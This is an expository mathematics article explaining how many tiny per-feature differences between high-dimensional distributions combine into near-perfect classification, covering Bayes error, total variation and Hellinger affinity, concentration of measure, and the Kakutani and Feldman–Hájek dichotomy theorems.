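# Why tiny differences between high-dimensional distributions can become perfectly separable, and when they do not

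## What does it mean to separate two distributions?

Classification means using measurements to decide which of several groups a data point belongs to, such as whether an email is spam or whether a person or a program wrote a page of text. Each measured number is a *feature*, and the number of features in one data point is its *dimension*, written d. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has d = 10,000. When d is large, two groups that look the same on each feature alone can still be easy to tell apart, because very small differences across thousands of features can add up to a large one.

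Suppose we have two classes of black-and-white images, and each image has 10,000 independent pixels. Each pixel is white with probability 0.50 in class A and 0.52 in class B. A histogram of any one pixel shows 50% black and 50% white for class A, and 48% black and 52% white for class B, so the two histograms look almost identical. A rule that looks at one pixel and answers "B" whenever it is white is right 51% of the time. But if the rule instead counts the white pixels in the whole image and answers "B" when there are more than 5,100, it is right about 98% of the time.

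A *distribution* assigns a probability to every possible data point. Class A is a distribution over all possible 10,000-pixel images, and a histogram of one pixel shows only a small part of it, which can be badly misleading. For example, images might have just two pixels, which always match in one class and always differ in the other. If each pixel is white half the time in both classes, the single-pixel histograms are identical, but a rule that compares the two pixels always identifies the class correctly.

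### Overlap and the lowest possible error

A *classifier* is any rule that assigns a class to each possible data point. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error that any classifier could reach if both distributions were fully known. It depends on how much the distributions overlap, and a small example is enough to show how. Suppose a single feature takes three values, and 1,000 cases come from each class:

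| Value | Cases from A | Cases from B | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | A | 200 |
| Medium | 300 | 300 | 1 | either | 300 |
| High | 200 | 500 | 0.4 | B | 200 |

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a data point is under distribution A than under distribution B. The best classifier labels a point "A" when the ratio is above 1 and "B" when it is below. It makes 700 errors in 2,000 cases, so its error rate, called the Bayes error, is 35%.

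The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event "low" has probability 0.5 under A and 0.2 under B, a gap of 0.3, and no event has a larger gap. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome, which here is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The Bayes error in the table is (1 − TV)/2 = (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35.

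The match is no accident. At each value x the best classifier loses the smaller of the two probabilities, P(x) or Q(x), and the smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus their difference. Over all values the sums come to 2 and the absolute differences to twice the total variation distance, so the smaller probabilities add up to one minus that distance. Each class supplies half the cases, which brings in another factor of one half:

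Bayes error = ½ Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ (1 − TV)

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and call the sum the "statistical similarity" of the two distributions. The total variation distance can also be computed from the likelihood ratio. *Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025) gives it as half the average distance of the ratio from 1, with the average taken over the distribution in the denominator. In the table that average is 0.6, so the total variation distance is 0.3. If the ratio is almost always close to 1, no classifier can do much better than guessing.

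All this assumes that the classes are equally likely. *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) states the general version, which weights each distribution by its class's share of the cases before taking differences. If nine cases in ten come from class A, the best classifier for the table labels every case A. Its error is 10%, down from 35%, even though it ignores the feature. An accuracy of 90% therefore means little until one knows the class shares. Changing the shares also changes which mistakes the best classifier makes. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with $f$-Divergences* (2025) describes the best available trade-offs between false positives and false negatives as a curve, and the class shares determine which point on it has the lowest total error.

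For the two image classes, the Bayes error is easy to calculate because every pixel has the same probabilities and only the count of white pixels matters. It is harder to calculate when the probabilities differ from pixel to pixel. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (2024) studies this case as a problem of combining many independent yes/no clues of unequal reliability, and bounds the error of the best way to combine them. Earlier work had shown that computing the overlap exactly is #P-hard even for independent features, so an efficient exact method very probably does not exist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built on that work and found an efficient approximation for independent features. They also proved that if each feature may depend directly on two others, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the overlap is zero. These results are for distributions that someone has written down in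 full. Nobody has done that for photographs or English prose, so the Bayes error for most real data is unknown, although it has a definite value.

### Three claims behind one word

Calling two classes "separable" can mean quite different things. One meaning is that their distributions barely overlap, so the total variation distance is close to 1 and the Bayes error is close to 0. This depends only on the distributions, not on data or training.

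They may instead mean that some rule splits a particular sample so that each class falls entirely on its own side. In that case they have to say what kind of rule they mean. A common choice is a linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, call a point linearly separable from a finite set if some weighted sum is larger at that point than at any point in the set.

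Separating two distributions can also mean that a trained classifier predicts new cases well. The usual measure is *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct answers on cases not used in training.

Splitting a sample is easy. A lookup table that stores each training case with its label will split any sample without duplicates, whatever the labels are, but it can't classify a new case. In high dimensions, linear rules can also split many samples regardless of the labels. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) gives the example of 2.7 million points drawn uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball. With probability above 0.99, every one of those points has a linear rule that separates it from all the others. If someone labeled a random point "A" and the rest "B", a linear rule would split the sample perfectly, even though all the points come from one distribution.

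A small overlap also doesn't guarantee that a particular type of rule can separate two distributions. Suppose class A fills a disc and class B fills a ring around it. The Bayes error is zero, but no straight line will separate the classes in a reasonably large sample.

A small overlap does not guarantee good predictions either. The Bayes error assumes full knowledge of the distributions, but a learner has only a limited number of labelled examples per class, the training size N. Someone who already knows that class B is slightly whiter everywhere only has to count white pixels. But if they have to estimate each pixel's tendency separately from 20 images per class, the sampling error is about 0.16, while the true difference is only 0.02. Most of the differences they find will then be noise, even though the distributions are just as far apart.

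No classifier can beat the Bayes error, so if a classifier's true error rate is only 1% on new cases from two equally likely classes, the Bayes error is at most 1% and the total variation distance is at least 0.98. This bound applies only to the distributions those cases came from, and in practice it is a little less certain because held-out accuracy is estimated from a finite number of cases. A high error rate does not imply a high Bayes error, since a classifier stuck at 60% accuracy may simply be a poor one. Good predictions also do not imply a perfect split of the training sample. A rule with a 1% error rate will typically get about 100 cases wrong in a sample of 10,000, and if the same data point appears under both labels, no rule can split the sample perfectly.

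### Why counting works

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the share of heads will fall between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time. With 10,000 tosses the corresponding range is 0.49 to 0.51, and with a million it is 0.499 to 0.501. The share of heads varies less as the number of tosses grows, even though each toss remains just as unpredictable.

This is the simplest case of *concentration of measure*, the tendency of sums and other smooth functions of many weakly dependent variables to stay close to their typical value. The statistician David Donoho gives a more general version in his 2000 lecture *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*. If a function of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere cannot change faster than the point moves, the function is nearly constant. Large departures from its average are at least as rare as in a bell curve, and this bound does not get worse as the dimension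 grows. Donoho takes the name from the mathematician Vitali Milman, who credited Paul Lévy with the first modern recognition of the phenomenon.

An image from class A is like 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, so its count of white pixels is nearly always between 4,900 and 5,100. For class B, the range is 5,100 to 5,300. A cutoff at 5,100 therefore works, even though any single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. With more pixels of the same kind, the gap between the classes' average counts grows relative to the spread within each class, in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels. With infinitely many pixels, the overlap can disappear.

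The rule's accuracy depends heavily on the pixels being independent. If all 10,000 were copies of a single pixel, the count would be either 0 or 10,000, and the accuracy would fall back to 51%. Gorban and colleagues therefore require a distribution to be "genuinely" high-dimensional, and warn that the dimension that matters can be much lower than the number of features.

### The "curse" and the "blessing"

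Mathematicians wrote about the difficulties of high dimension long before its benefits. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions stage by stage, coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. He was describing a problem of computation, not of telling classes apart. Dynamic programming needs a table of a function's values on a grid, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, note that 100 values for each of three variables, a million entries in all, was more than the computers of the day could handle. They proposed using extra computing time in place of "additional memory capacity, which does not exist", by storing the coefficients of a polynomial approximation instead of the grid. For four variables, this could reduce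 100 million stored numbers to 126.

The term has since spread. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* applies it to problems, such as numerical integration and global optimisation, for which every possible algorithm provably needs an amount of computation that grows exponentially with dimension. Convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, is not one of them. Donoho describes a statistical form of the curse that bears more directly on classification. Suppose we estimate an unknown function of d features from N noisy cases, knowing only that it does not change too abruptly. In the worst case, the squared error of any method shrinks no faster than N to the power −2/(2+d). With ten features, an error of 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01, requires something like a trillion cases.

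The word "blessing" came forty years after Bellman's "curse". Paul Kainen suggested in 1997 that a large number of parameters can make computation easier, so dimensionality might be a blessing in disguise for anyone with a suitable way of computing. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) traces this idea to the observation that simple common-sense methods can give almost surely optimal results on high-dimensional problems. Donoho made the phrase prominent in his 2000 lecture, though others were evidently close to it. In *High-dimensional data analysis*, a 2006 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the blogger was disappointed to find that Donoho had used it first.

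Of Donoho's three blessings, concentration of measure matters most for separating distributions. Another is that exact answers often become simpler as the dimension goes to infinity, and these simpler answers remain useful in much lower dimensions. For example, one result about the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix (the variance along the direction in which the data vary most) works in as few as five dimensions. The remaining one applies to data such as spectra and images, where the many features are samples from one underlying curve or surface. Finer sampling then adds features without adding much complexity, because neighbouring values are nearly the same. But these near-copies also add little new evidence for classification.

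Gorban and colleagues trace both the curse and the blessing of dimensionality to concentration of measure. In high dimensions, the distances between random points cluster around their average. This makes it difficult to classify a case by its nearest neighbours, because they are barely closer than the other points. The same kind of clustering also keeps the white-pixel counts of each image class within a narrow range.

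## How do many tiny differences add up to near-perfect classification?

Counting white pixels works because the gap between the two classes grows faster than the noise as the number of pixels increases. When the features follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), the accuracy has an exact formula. Suppose each data point has d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in class A and δ in class B. If this *per-feature difference* δ is 0.1, the two classes' bell curves for any one feature almost coincide.

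### A small shift in every feature

Add up all the features of a data point. The total averages 0 in class A and dδ in class B, so the gap between the classes grows in proportion to d. The noise grows more slowly. Variances of independent features add, so the total has variance d and standard deviation √d. Dividing the gap by the noise gives the distance between the classes in standard deviations:

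D = dδ / √d = δ√d

The obvious cutoff is halfway between the two averages, at dδ/2. It lies D/2 standard deviations from each, and the rule errs only when noise carries a total past it. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the accuracy is Φ(D/2). For δ = 0.1 this gives:

| Features (d) | Gap between average totals | Standard deviation of the total | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
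| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | 3.16 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | above 99.9999% |

With 10,000 features, the rule makes about one mistake in 3.5 million cases. The formula also explains the result for the black-and-white images. Each pixel's mean differs by 0.02 between the two classes, and its standard deviation is about 0.5, so δ is 0.04, D is 4 and the accuracy is Φ(2), or about 98%.

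No rule can do better than the halfway rule, because it always picks the more probable class. For a single feature with value x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of B to A is δx − δ²/2. Likelihood ratios of independent features multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum is positive exactly when the total exceeds dδ/2. In *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) show that the total variation distance is exactly the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within D/2 of zero, which is 2Φ(D/2) − 1. The Bayes error is therefore 1 − Φ(D/2).

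D is the simplest case of the *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance between two class means after adjusting for the variance and correlation of the features. Del Giudice (2022) reviews this distance as a measure of sex differences, alongside Cohen's d, its single-variable equivalent.

In practice, the differences vary in size and sign across features. If class B is higher by 0.1 on half the features and lower by 0.1 on the other half, the plain total has the same average in both classes, so it can't distinguish them. The log-likelihood ratio avoids this problem by multiplying each feature by its own difference before adding. With differences δ₁ to δ_d, this weighted sum gives D = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), so D is still 0.1√d in the example.

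An accuracy of 99% needs D = 4.65, and so about 21.6/δ² features, which is roughly 2,200 for δ = 0.1 and 216,000 for δ = 0.01. *A Two-round Variant of EM for Gaussian Mixtures* (2013) suggests picturing two "c-separated" Gaussians as differing by c on every coordinate, and notes that even with c = 1/100 their spheres share only a tiny fraction of their volume when the dimension is large. For a difference that small, "large" has to mean hundreds of thousands of features. With 1,000 features and δ = 0.01, the best accuracy is only 56%.

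*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same arithmetic to explain why image classifiers can be fragile. Each feature has mean +η in one class and −η in the other. The average of the features, which the paper calls a "meta-feature", gives the right class more than 99% of the time once η reaches 3/√d. But an opponent who can move every feature by 2η towards the wrong class reverses the sign of each feature's mean, and accuracy drops below 1%. With 10,000 features and η = 0.03, moving each feature by 0.06 standard deviations is enough, because these small shifts add up across features just as the small differences between classes do.

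### A difference in spread alone

Two classes can be far apart even if every feature has the same mean in both. Suppose all the means are 0, and the standard deviation σ is 1 in class A and 1.1 in class B. The sum of the features averages 0 in both classes. But the square of a feature averages 1 in class A and 1.21 in class B, so it makes sense to add up the squares instead. Their sum is the data point's squared distance from the origin.

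The squared length averages dσ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2d), so the length is about σ√d. Dividing the standard deviation of the squared length by twice the length gives the spread of the length, σ²√(2d) / (2σ√d) = σ/√2. The dimension d cancels, so the spread stays at about 0.7σ even as added features make the length grow without limit.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that for σ = 1 the variance of the length is at most 2 in any dimension. In a simulation with 100 random points, the average length was 10.10 with 100 features and 1,000.03 with a million, and the variances were 0.54 and 0.44. The points lie in a shell that is very thin compared with its radius. Although a Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, the region around the centre holds a negligible share of the probability (*SunBURST*, 2026) because it has so little volume.

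Each class has its own shell. The gap between them is 0.1√d, while their thickness hardly changes, so they move apart as d grows. Michelucci and Venturini (2026), in *The Infinite-Dimensional Nature of Spectroscopy and Why Models Succeed, Fail, and Mislead*, plot the lengths for this very pair of classes. The two humps overlap heavily with 2 features and hardly at all with 5,000. The best possible accuracies are approximately:

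| Features (d) | Typical length, class A | Typical length, class B | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 68% |
| 500 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 93% |
| 5,000 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 99.9999% |

To find the best cutoff, add up the log-likelihood ratios as before and see where the sum changes sign. With σ₁ the smaller standard deviation and σ₂ the larger, a point belongs to the wider class when its squared length exceeds

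T = d · ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²)

For σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.1, the cutoff T is 1.098d. With 5,000 features, T is 5,492, which corresponds to a length of 74.1, a little under halfway between the shells. Michelucci and Venturini print the formula with the two terms of the denominator swapped, which makes T negative. The rule would then put every point in the wider class, because squared lengths are never negative. This is presumably a misprint, since they report accuracies close to 100%.

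The separation again depends on √d. Devroye and colleagues show that the total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is within constant factors of an expression capped at 1. For independent features, that expression is the square root of the sum of the squared relative differences in variance. Here each variance differs by 21%, so the expression is 0.21√d before the cap. The constants (1/100 and 3/2) are loose, so the calculation from squared lengths is much more useful for finding actual accuracies.

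The choice of classifier still matters. Wegner shows that two random points from a Gaussian with σ = 1 lie about √(2d) apart. With 5,000 features, two points from class A are about 100 apart, and two points from class B are about 110 apart. A point from A and a point from B are about 105 apart, so points in class B are closer to class A than to each other. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would therefore answer "A" almost every time and be right about half the time, while a rule that checks each point's length makes about one mistake in a million.

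### Independent features of any kind

Most real features don't follow bell curves, but small differences still add up if the features are independent. The *Hellinger affinity* is a convenient measure of how much two distributions P and Q of one feature overlap. It is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all values x, and it equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no value in common. For the feature in the earlier table, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in class A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in class B, the affinity is √0.10 + √0.09 + √0.10 = 0.932.

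If two features are independent, the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the affinity of the pair is the product of the two affinities. *A general method for lower bounds on fluctuations of random variables* (2017) gives this product rule as the main reason for using the measure. With d independent features of equal affinity ρ, the joint affinity is ρ^d, which falls exponentially as d grows.

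The total variation distance has no such product rule, but the joint affinity, R, confines it to a range:

1 − R ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − R²)

The left-hand bound holds because the smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the square root of their product. Summing this inequality over all data points shows that the overlap 1 − TV is at most R, so the Bayes error is at most R/2. The right-hand bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) states both bounds.

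With one copy of the three-value feature, the Bayes error is 35%. With 10 independent copies it is at most 25%, with 50 at most 1.5%, and with 100 at most 0.05%. By the right-hand bound, the error with 50 copies can't be below about 0.02%. For Gaussian features with equal spread, the joint affinity is exp(−D²/8). With 10,000 such features and δ = 0.1, the error is therefore at most about 1.9 in a million, and its actual value is 0.29 in a million.

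The affinity also shows why the sum of many weak, often misleading clues so rarely points to the wrong class. Let L be the sum of every feature's log-likelihood ratio of A to B, so that the best classifier predicts A when L is positive. Suppose a data point comes from B.

1. The classifier can only be wrong if L ≥ 0, which is the same as exp(L/2) ≥ 1.
2. A quantity that is never negative can't reach 1 more often than its average value (Markov's inequality). The error rate is therefore at most the average of exp(L/2) over class B.
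3. exp(L/2) is the product of √(P/Q) over the features. Because the features are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages.
4. The average of √(P/Q) under Q is the sum of Q·√(P/Q), or √(PQ), over all values. This is the feature's affinity.

The error rate in class B is therefore at most R, and the same steps give the same bound, called a Chernoff bound, for class A. Any one feature may well favour the wrong class, but L is wrong only if the misleading features together outweigh all the others, and the probability of that falls exponentially with d.

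Classifying one data point with d independent features that all follow the same pair of distributions is the same problem as telling those two distributions apart from d independent observations. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that the number of observations needed to bring the error below 10% is on the order of 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, one minus the affinity. The same rule of thumb therefore applies to the number of features. For Gaussian features with δ = 0.1, 1/H² is about 800, and the exact number from Φ(D/2) is 657.

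### When the differences are too small

Since D = δ√d, the best possible accuracy depends on how δ compares with 1/√d. If δ equals 1/√d, D is 1 and the best accuracy is 69% for any number of features. Doubling δ raises it to 84%, and making δ five times 1/√d raises it to 99.4%. Near-perfect classification therefore needs δ to be several times 1/√d. With 10,000 features, 1/√d is 0.01, so a per-feature difference of 0.05 allows 99.4% accuracy, while a difference of 0.001 allows only 52%.

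For a fixed δ, however small, adding enough features will separate the classes, as long as the features are independent and each brings the same difference. But if δ shrinks faster than 1/√d as features are added, more features don't help. For example, if δ = 1/d, the gap between the average totals stays at 1 while the noise keeps growing, so the best accuracy falls towards 50%.

In other cases, only a few features differ. If 25 features differ by 0.2 each, D is 1, and adding a million features that have the same distribution in both classes leaves it at 1. The extra features don't reduce accuracy if the classifier is built to ignore them. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) shows that a classifier that must find the useful features from training data has its own sharp boundary between chance and near-perfect accuracy.

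Outside the Gaussian case, the threshold needs care because the size of a difference depends on how one measures it. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, compares two pairs of classes with d yes/no features. In the first pair, each feature is "yes" with probability 1/d in one class and never in the other. In the second pair, the probabilities are ½ + 1/(2d) and ½ − 1/(2d). The total variation distance for a single feature is 1/d in both pairs, far below 1/√d. Over all d features, however, the distance exceeds 0.63 for the first pair and is at most 1/√d for the second. With 10,000 features, the best accuracy is about 82% for the first pair and at most 50.5% for the second.

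The first pair is much easier to tell apart because only one class can produce a "yes", so a single "yes" identifies the class. A data point from that class has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In the second pair, every answer is almost equally likely under both classes.

Measuring the difference in standard deviations removes most of the discrepancy. A feature that is "yes" once in 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.0001 is a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is 1/√d. For the nearly even coins, the same gap is only 0.0002 standard deviations. Avital and colleagues give a formula for coin flips that covers both cases. Up to a constant factor, the total variation distance is the smallest of 1, √d times the gap in standard deviations, and d times the raw gap. The last term matters when "yes" is so rare that a data point is unlikely to contain even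 one.

If d independent features of any kind each have a total variation distance of t between the classes, the argument Avital and colleagues use implies that the overlap 1 − TV is at most exp(−dt²/2). A t well above 1/√d is therefore always enough for near-perfect separation, though it isn't always necessary, as the rare "yes" answers show.

### Judging one feature at a time

People often argue that two groups can't really be distinct because they overlap on some trait, a mistake some writers call the "univariate fallacy". *The Univariate Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with 40 independent features. Each takes the value 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities 4/16, 7/16, 4/16 and 1/16 in one class and 1/16, 4/16, 7/16 and 4/16 in the other. Seeing a 2 favours the first class by only 1.75 to 1, so a guess based on it is wrong almost four times in ten. For one randomly drawn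 point in the post, multiplying the likelihood ratios of all 40 features gives a probability of 0.99999 for the correct class. The affinity bound limits the average error over all draws. Each feature has an affinity of 0.911, so the joint affinity is about 0.025 and the Bayes error is at most 1.2%.

An older dispute in human genetics concerns the same point. In 1972 Richard Lewontin argued that genetic data do not justify dividing humans into populations or ethnic groups, since about 85% of genetic variation lies within populations. *Human genetic diversity* (2003), subtitled "Lewontin's fallacy", rejects this inference because most of the information that distinguishes populations lies in the correlations between genetic factors. In the Gaussian example with δ = 0.1, 99.75% of the variance of every feature lies within the classes, yet 10,000 features identify the class almost without error.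 The features are independent within each class, but they become slightly correlated when the classes are mixed, because a point that is high on one feature is a little more likely to come from class B and so to be high on the others. Near-perfect classification is therefore possible even when most variation lies within groups. It doesn't make the differences on individual features larger, or show that they matter for any particular purpose.

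A reader of the LessWrong post reasonably objected that there may be nothing special about having many dimensions, and that the original features may just be a bad choice of axes. If a flat boundary separates two clouds of points, projecting the points onto the line perpendicular to that boundary gives a single variable on which the clouds don't overlap.

Such an axis exists when the class means differ. It is the weighted sum derived above, in which each feature counts in proportion to its own difference. Constructing it means combining all the features, so its existence doesn't show that any individual feature separates the classes well. The post's author replied that the original features may be real measurements, such as stem length and petal colour, while the combined variable is artificial and harder to interpret.

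The best axis is also hard to find by chance. With 10,000 features and δ = 0.1, the class means are 10 standard deviations apart along the best axis, but typically only about 0.1 apart along a randomly chosen one, which is no better than for a single feature. This follows from a result in Wegner's notes about the inner product of a random vector with a fixed one.

When the classes differ only in spread, the squared length, which is the sum of the squared features, separates the shells. No weighted sum of the features separates them well, because each has the same mean in both classes and a standard deviation only 10% larger in class B. A rule based on any one weighted sum is therefore right at most 52% of the time, however many features there are. In both cases, and for independent features in general, the variable to use is the sum of the features' log-likelihood ratios.

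## What happens with infinitely many features?

The affinities of independent features multiply, so every new feature whose distribution differs between the classes lowers the joint affinity. But the product can keep falling without approaching zero. If the affinities are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the product never drops below 0.89, and the Bayes error stays above 27% however many features there are. If every affinity is 0.999, both the product and the Bayes error approach zero as features are added.

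In the limit, each data point is an infinite list of numbers. Two distributions over such lists are *mutually singular* if some set of lists has probability one under the first and zero under the second. The Bayes error is then zero. For black-and-white images with infinitely many pixels, one such set is the set of images whose share of white pixels converges to 0.50. By the law of large numbers, an image from class A is in this set with probability one, and an image from class B is in it with probability zero because its share converges to 0.52.

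Two distributions are *equivalent* if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Any event with positive probability in one class then also has positive probability in the other, so some classification error is unavoidable.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose feature i is "yes" with probability 1/(i+1)² in class A and never in class B. Any point with a "yes" must come from class A, so the distributions aren't equivalent. But half of all points from class A contain no "yes" and look exactly like points from class B. The best classifier assigns these points to class B and gets everything else right, so the Bayes error is 25%.

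### Kakutani's theorem

In 1948 Shizuo Kakutani proved that the in-between cases disappear under a mild condition. The features must be independent, and each feature taken alone must have equivalent distributions in the two classes, so that no single feature can ever rule a class out. If ρ_i is the affinity of feature i, everything depends on the infinite product ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃…:

- If the product stays above zero, the two classes are equivalent.
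- If the product falls to zero, they are mutually singular.

To prove this, let R_d be the product of the first d affinities, and suppose it falls to zero. By the bounds in the previous section, the best classifier for the first d features has an error rate of at most R_d in each class. We can choose a number of features that makes R_d at most 1/2, then a larger number that makes it at most 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and classify the same point again at each stage. These error rates have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one a point is misclassified only finitely many times. The set of points classified as A from some stage onwards therefore has probability one under A and zero under B.

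Now suppose the product has a positive limit. When features d+1 to m are added, the square root of the likelihood ratio of A to B changes, and the average squared change under B is 2 − 2ρ_{d+1}…ρ_m. The affinities in this expression multiply to almost 1 when d is large, so the average squared change approaches zero as d grows. The likelihood ratio therefore converges to a limit that converts probabilities under B into probabilities under A, so any event with probability zero under B also has probability zero under A. The same argument with the classes swapped completes the proof.

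LePage and Mandrekar (1972), in *Equivalence-singularity dichotomies from zero-one laws*, derive the theorem differently, using a zero–one law, which makes it clearer why there is no intermediate case. Under such a law, any event that no finite number of independent features can affect has probability 0 or 1. Convergence of the likelihood ratio to zero is one of these events, because any finite set of features only multiplies the ratio by a positive number. So the ratio converges to zero for almost every point of a class or for almost none.

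### How fast the differences can shrink

For Gaussian features with equal spread, the joint affinity is exp(−D²/8), where D² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … is the sum of the squared differences. The affinity is positive exactly when this sum is finite, in which case the classes are equivalent and the best accuracy is Φ(D/2). *On the use of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces in functional classification* (2015) gives the matching formula for Gaussian random curves, with a Bayes error of zero in the singular case.

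Two examples show how fine the line is. In one, feature i differs by δ_i = 1/i, and in the other by δ_i = 1/√i. Both start with a difference of one standard deviation and shrink towards zero. The best accuracies are:

| Features used | δ_i = 1/i | δ_i = 1/√i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 73.9% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 73.9% | 97.1% |
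| No limit | 73.9% | 100% |

With δ_i = 1/i, the squares add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so D never passes 1.28 and accuracy never passes 74%. Features after the first hundred add almost nothing to accuracy, even though infinitely many features differ and their differences add up to infinity.

With δ_i = 1/√i, the squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum has no upper limit, but it grows only like the logarithm of the number of features. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% slowly. It takes about 1.4 billion features to reach 99%, and roughly 20 quadrillion to reach 99.9%.

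Whether two classes are mutually singular or equivalent depends on how fast the differences shrink, not on their overall size. If δ_i = 0.01/√i, the classes are mutually singular, because the sum of δ_i² is a ten-thousandth of the harmonic series and is therefore still infinite. If δ_i = 10/i, the classes are equivalent, although D is 12.8 and the best classifier makes only about one mistake in 14 billion cases.

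### The Feldman–Hájek theorem

Kakutani's theorem requires independent features. Ten years later, Feldman (1958) and Hájek (1958) separately removed this requirement for Gaussian distributions. Feldman's *Equivalence and Perpendicularity of Gaussian Processes* proved that two Gaussian distributions are always either equivalent or mutually singular (he called this "perpendicular"). Hájek's *On a property of normal distributions of any stochastic process*, published in Russian, gave the same dichotomy.

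Special cases were already known. R. H. Cameron and W. T. Martin, for instance, had shown that two Brownian motions with different variances are mutually singular. Feldman presented his own theorem as a generalisation of one case of Kakutani's. He remarks partway through the proof that a zero–one law would already give the either-or result, but he goes on because he wants the precise conditions. These conditions make the theorem useful for classification.

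To state them, it helps to describe a Gaussian distribution by its own axes, the directions along which its coordinates vary independently. Let λ_i be the variance along axis i. For data points to have finite length, the variances must add up to a finite total, so they shrink towards zero as i grows. Santoro, Waghmare and Panaretos (2026), in *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon*, list three conditions, and two Gaussians are equivalent exactly when all three hold:

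1. Both distributions have the same Cameron–Martin space.
2. The difference between their means lies in that space.
3. Their covariances S₁ and S₂ satisfy S₁ = S₂^½ (I + H) S₂^½, where I is the identity, H is a Hilbert–Schmidt operator and I + H is positive.

The *Cameron–Martin space* of a Gaussian is the set of mean shifts that leave it equivalent to the original. A shift that moves the mean by ν_i along axis i belongs to this space if the sum of ν_i²/λ_i is finite. Since ν_i/√λ_i is the shift along that axis in standard deviations, this is the same test as before, with the axes in place of the original features. The first condition therefore requires that the same mean shifts preserve equivalence for both classes. Equivalently, the two classes' variances must be within some fixed factor of each other, with the same factor for every direction.

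An operator here is an infinite table of numbers that turns one infinite list into another. It is *Hilbert–Schmidt* if the squares of its entries have a finite sum. The operator H describes the relative differences between the two covariances. If both classes have the same axes, with variance λ_i along axis i in one class and λ_i(1 + h_i) in the other, the third condition is that the sum of h_i² is finite.

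The off-diagonal entries of H matter too. Suppose the features come in pairs and every feature is standard Gaussian in both classes, so no single feature differs between them, as in the two-pixel images at the start. The two features in a pair are independent in class A but have a correlation of 0.1 in class B. Each pair adds 0.1² to the total twice, so with infinitely many pairs the total is infinite and the classes are mutually singular. Shrinking each pair's scale to give the points a finite length doesn't change this.

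If the covariances of two Gaussian classes differ enough to make the classes perfectly separable, shifting the means can't change that. Santoro and colleagues note that two Gaussians are mutually singular if either the difference in means or the difference in covariances would be enough by itself, with the difference in means measured relative to the average of the two covariances.

### Rescaling and shifting

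Suppose class A is centred at zero, and class B is class A with every number multiplied by 1.001. Each variance grows by a factor of 1.001², so h_i is about 0.002 on every axis. The sum of h_i² over infinitely many axes is infinite, so the classes are mutually singular. The same is true for any positive factor other than one. In the notation of Santoro and colleagues, H is ε times the identity, which is not Hilbert–Schmidt for any ε above zero.

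The rule that separates the two classes uses the squared length from the previous section, with each coordinate first divided by its standard deviation in class A. As the number of features grows, the average of the squares tends to 1 in class A and to about 1.002 in class B. With finitely many features, the rule still makes errors. When the standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.001, it takes about 11 million independent features to reach 99% accuracy.

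The result holds only if the Gaussian varies in infinitely many directions. If the infinitely many features are all combinations of five underlying numbers, rescaling leaves the classes equivalent.

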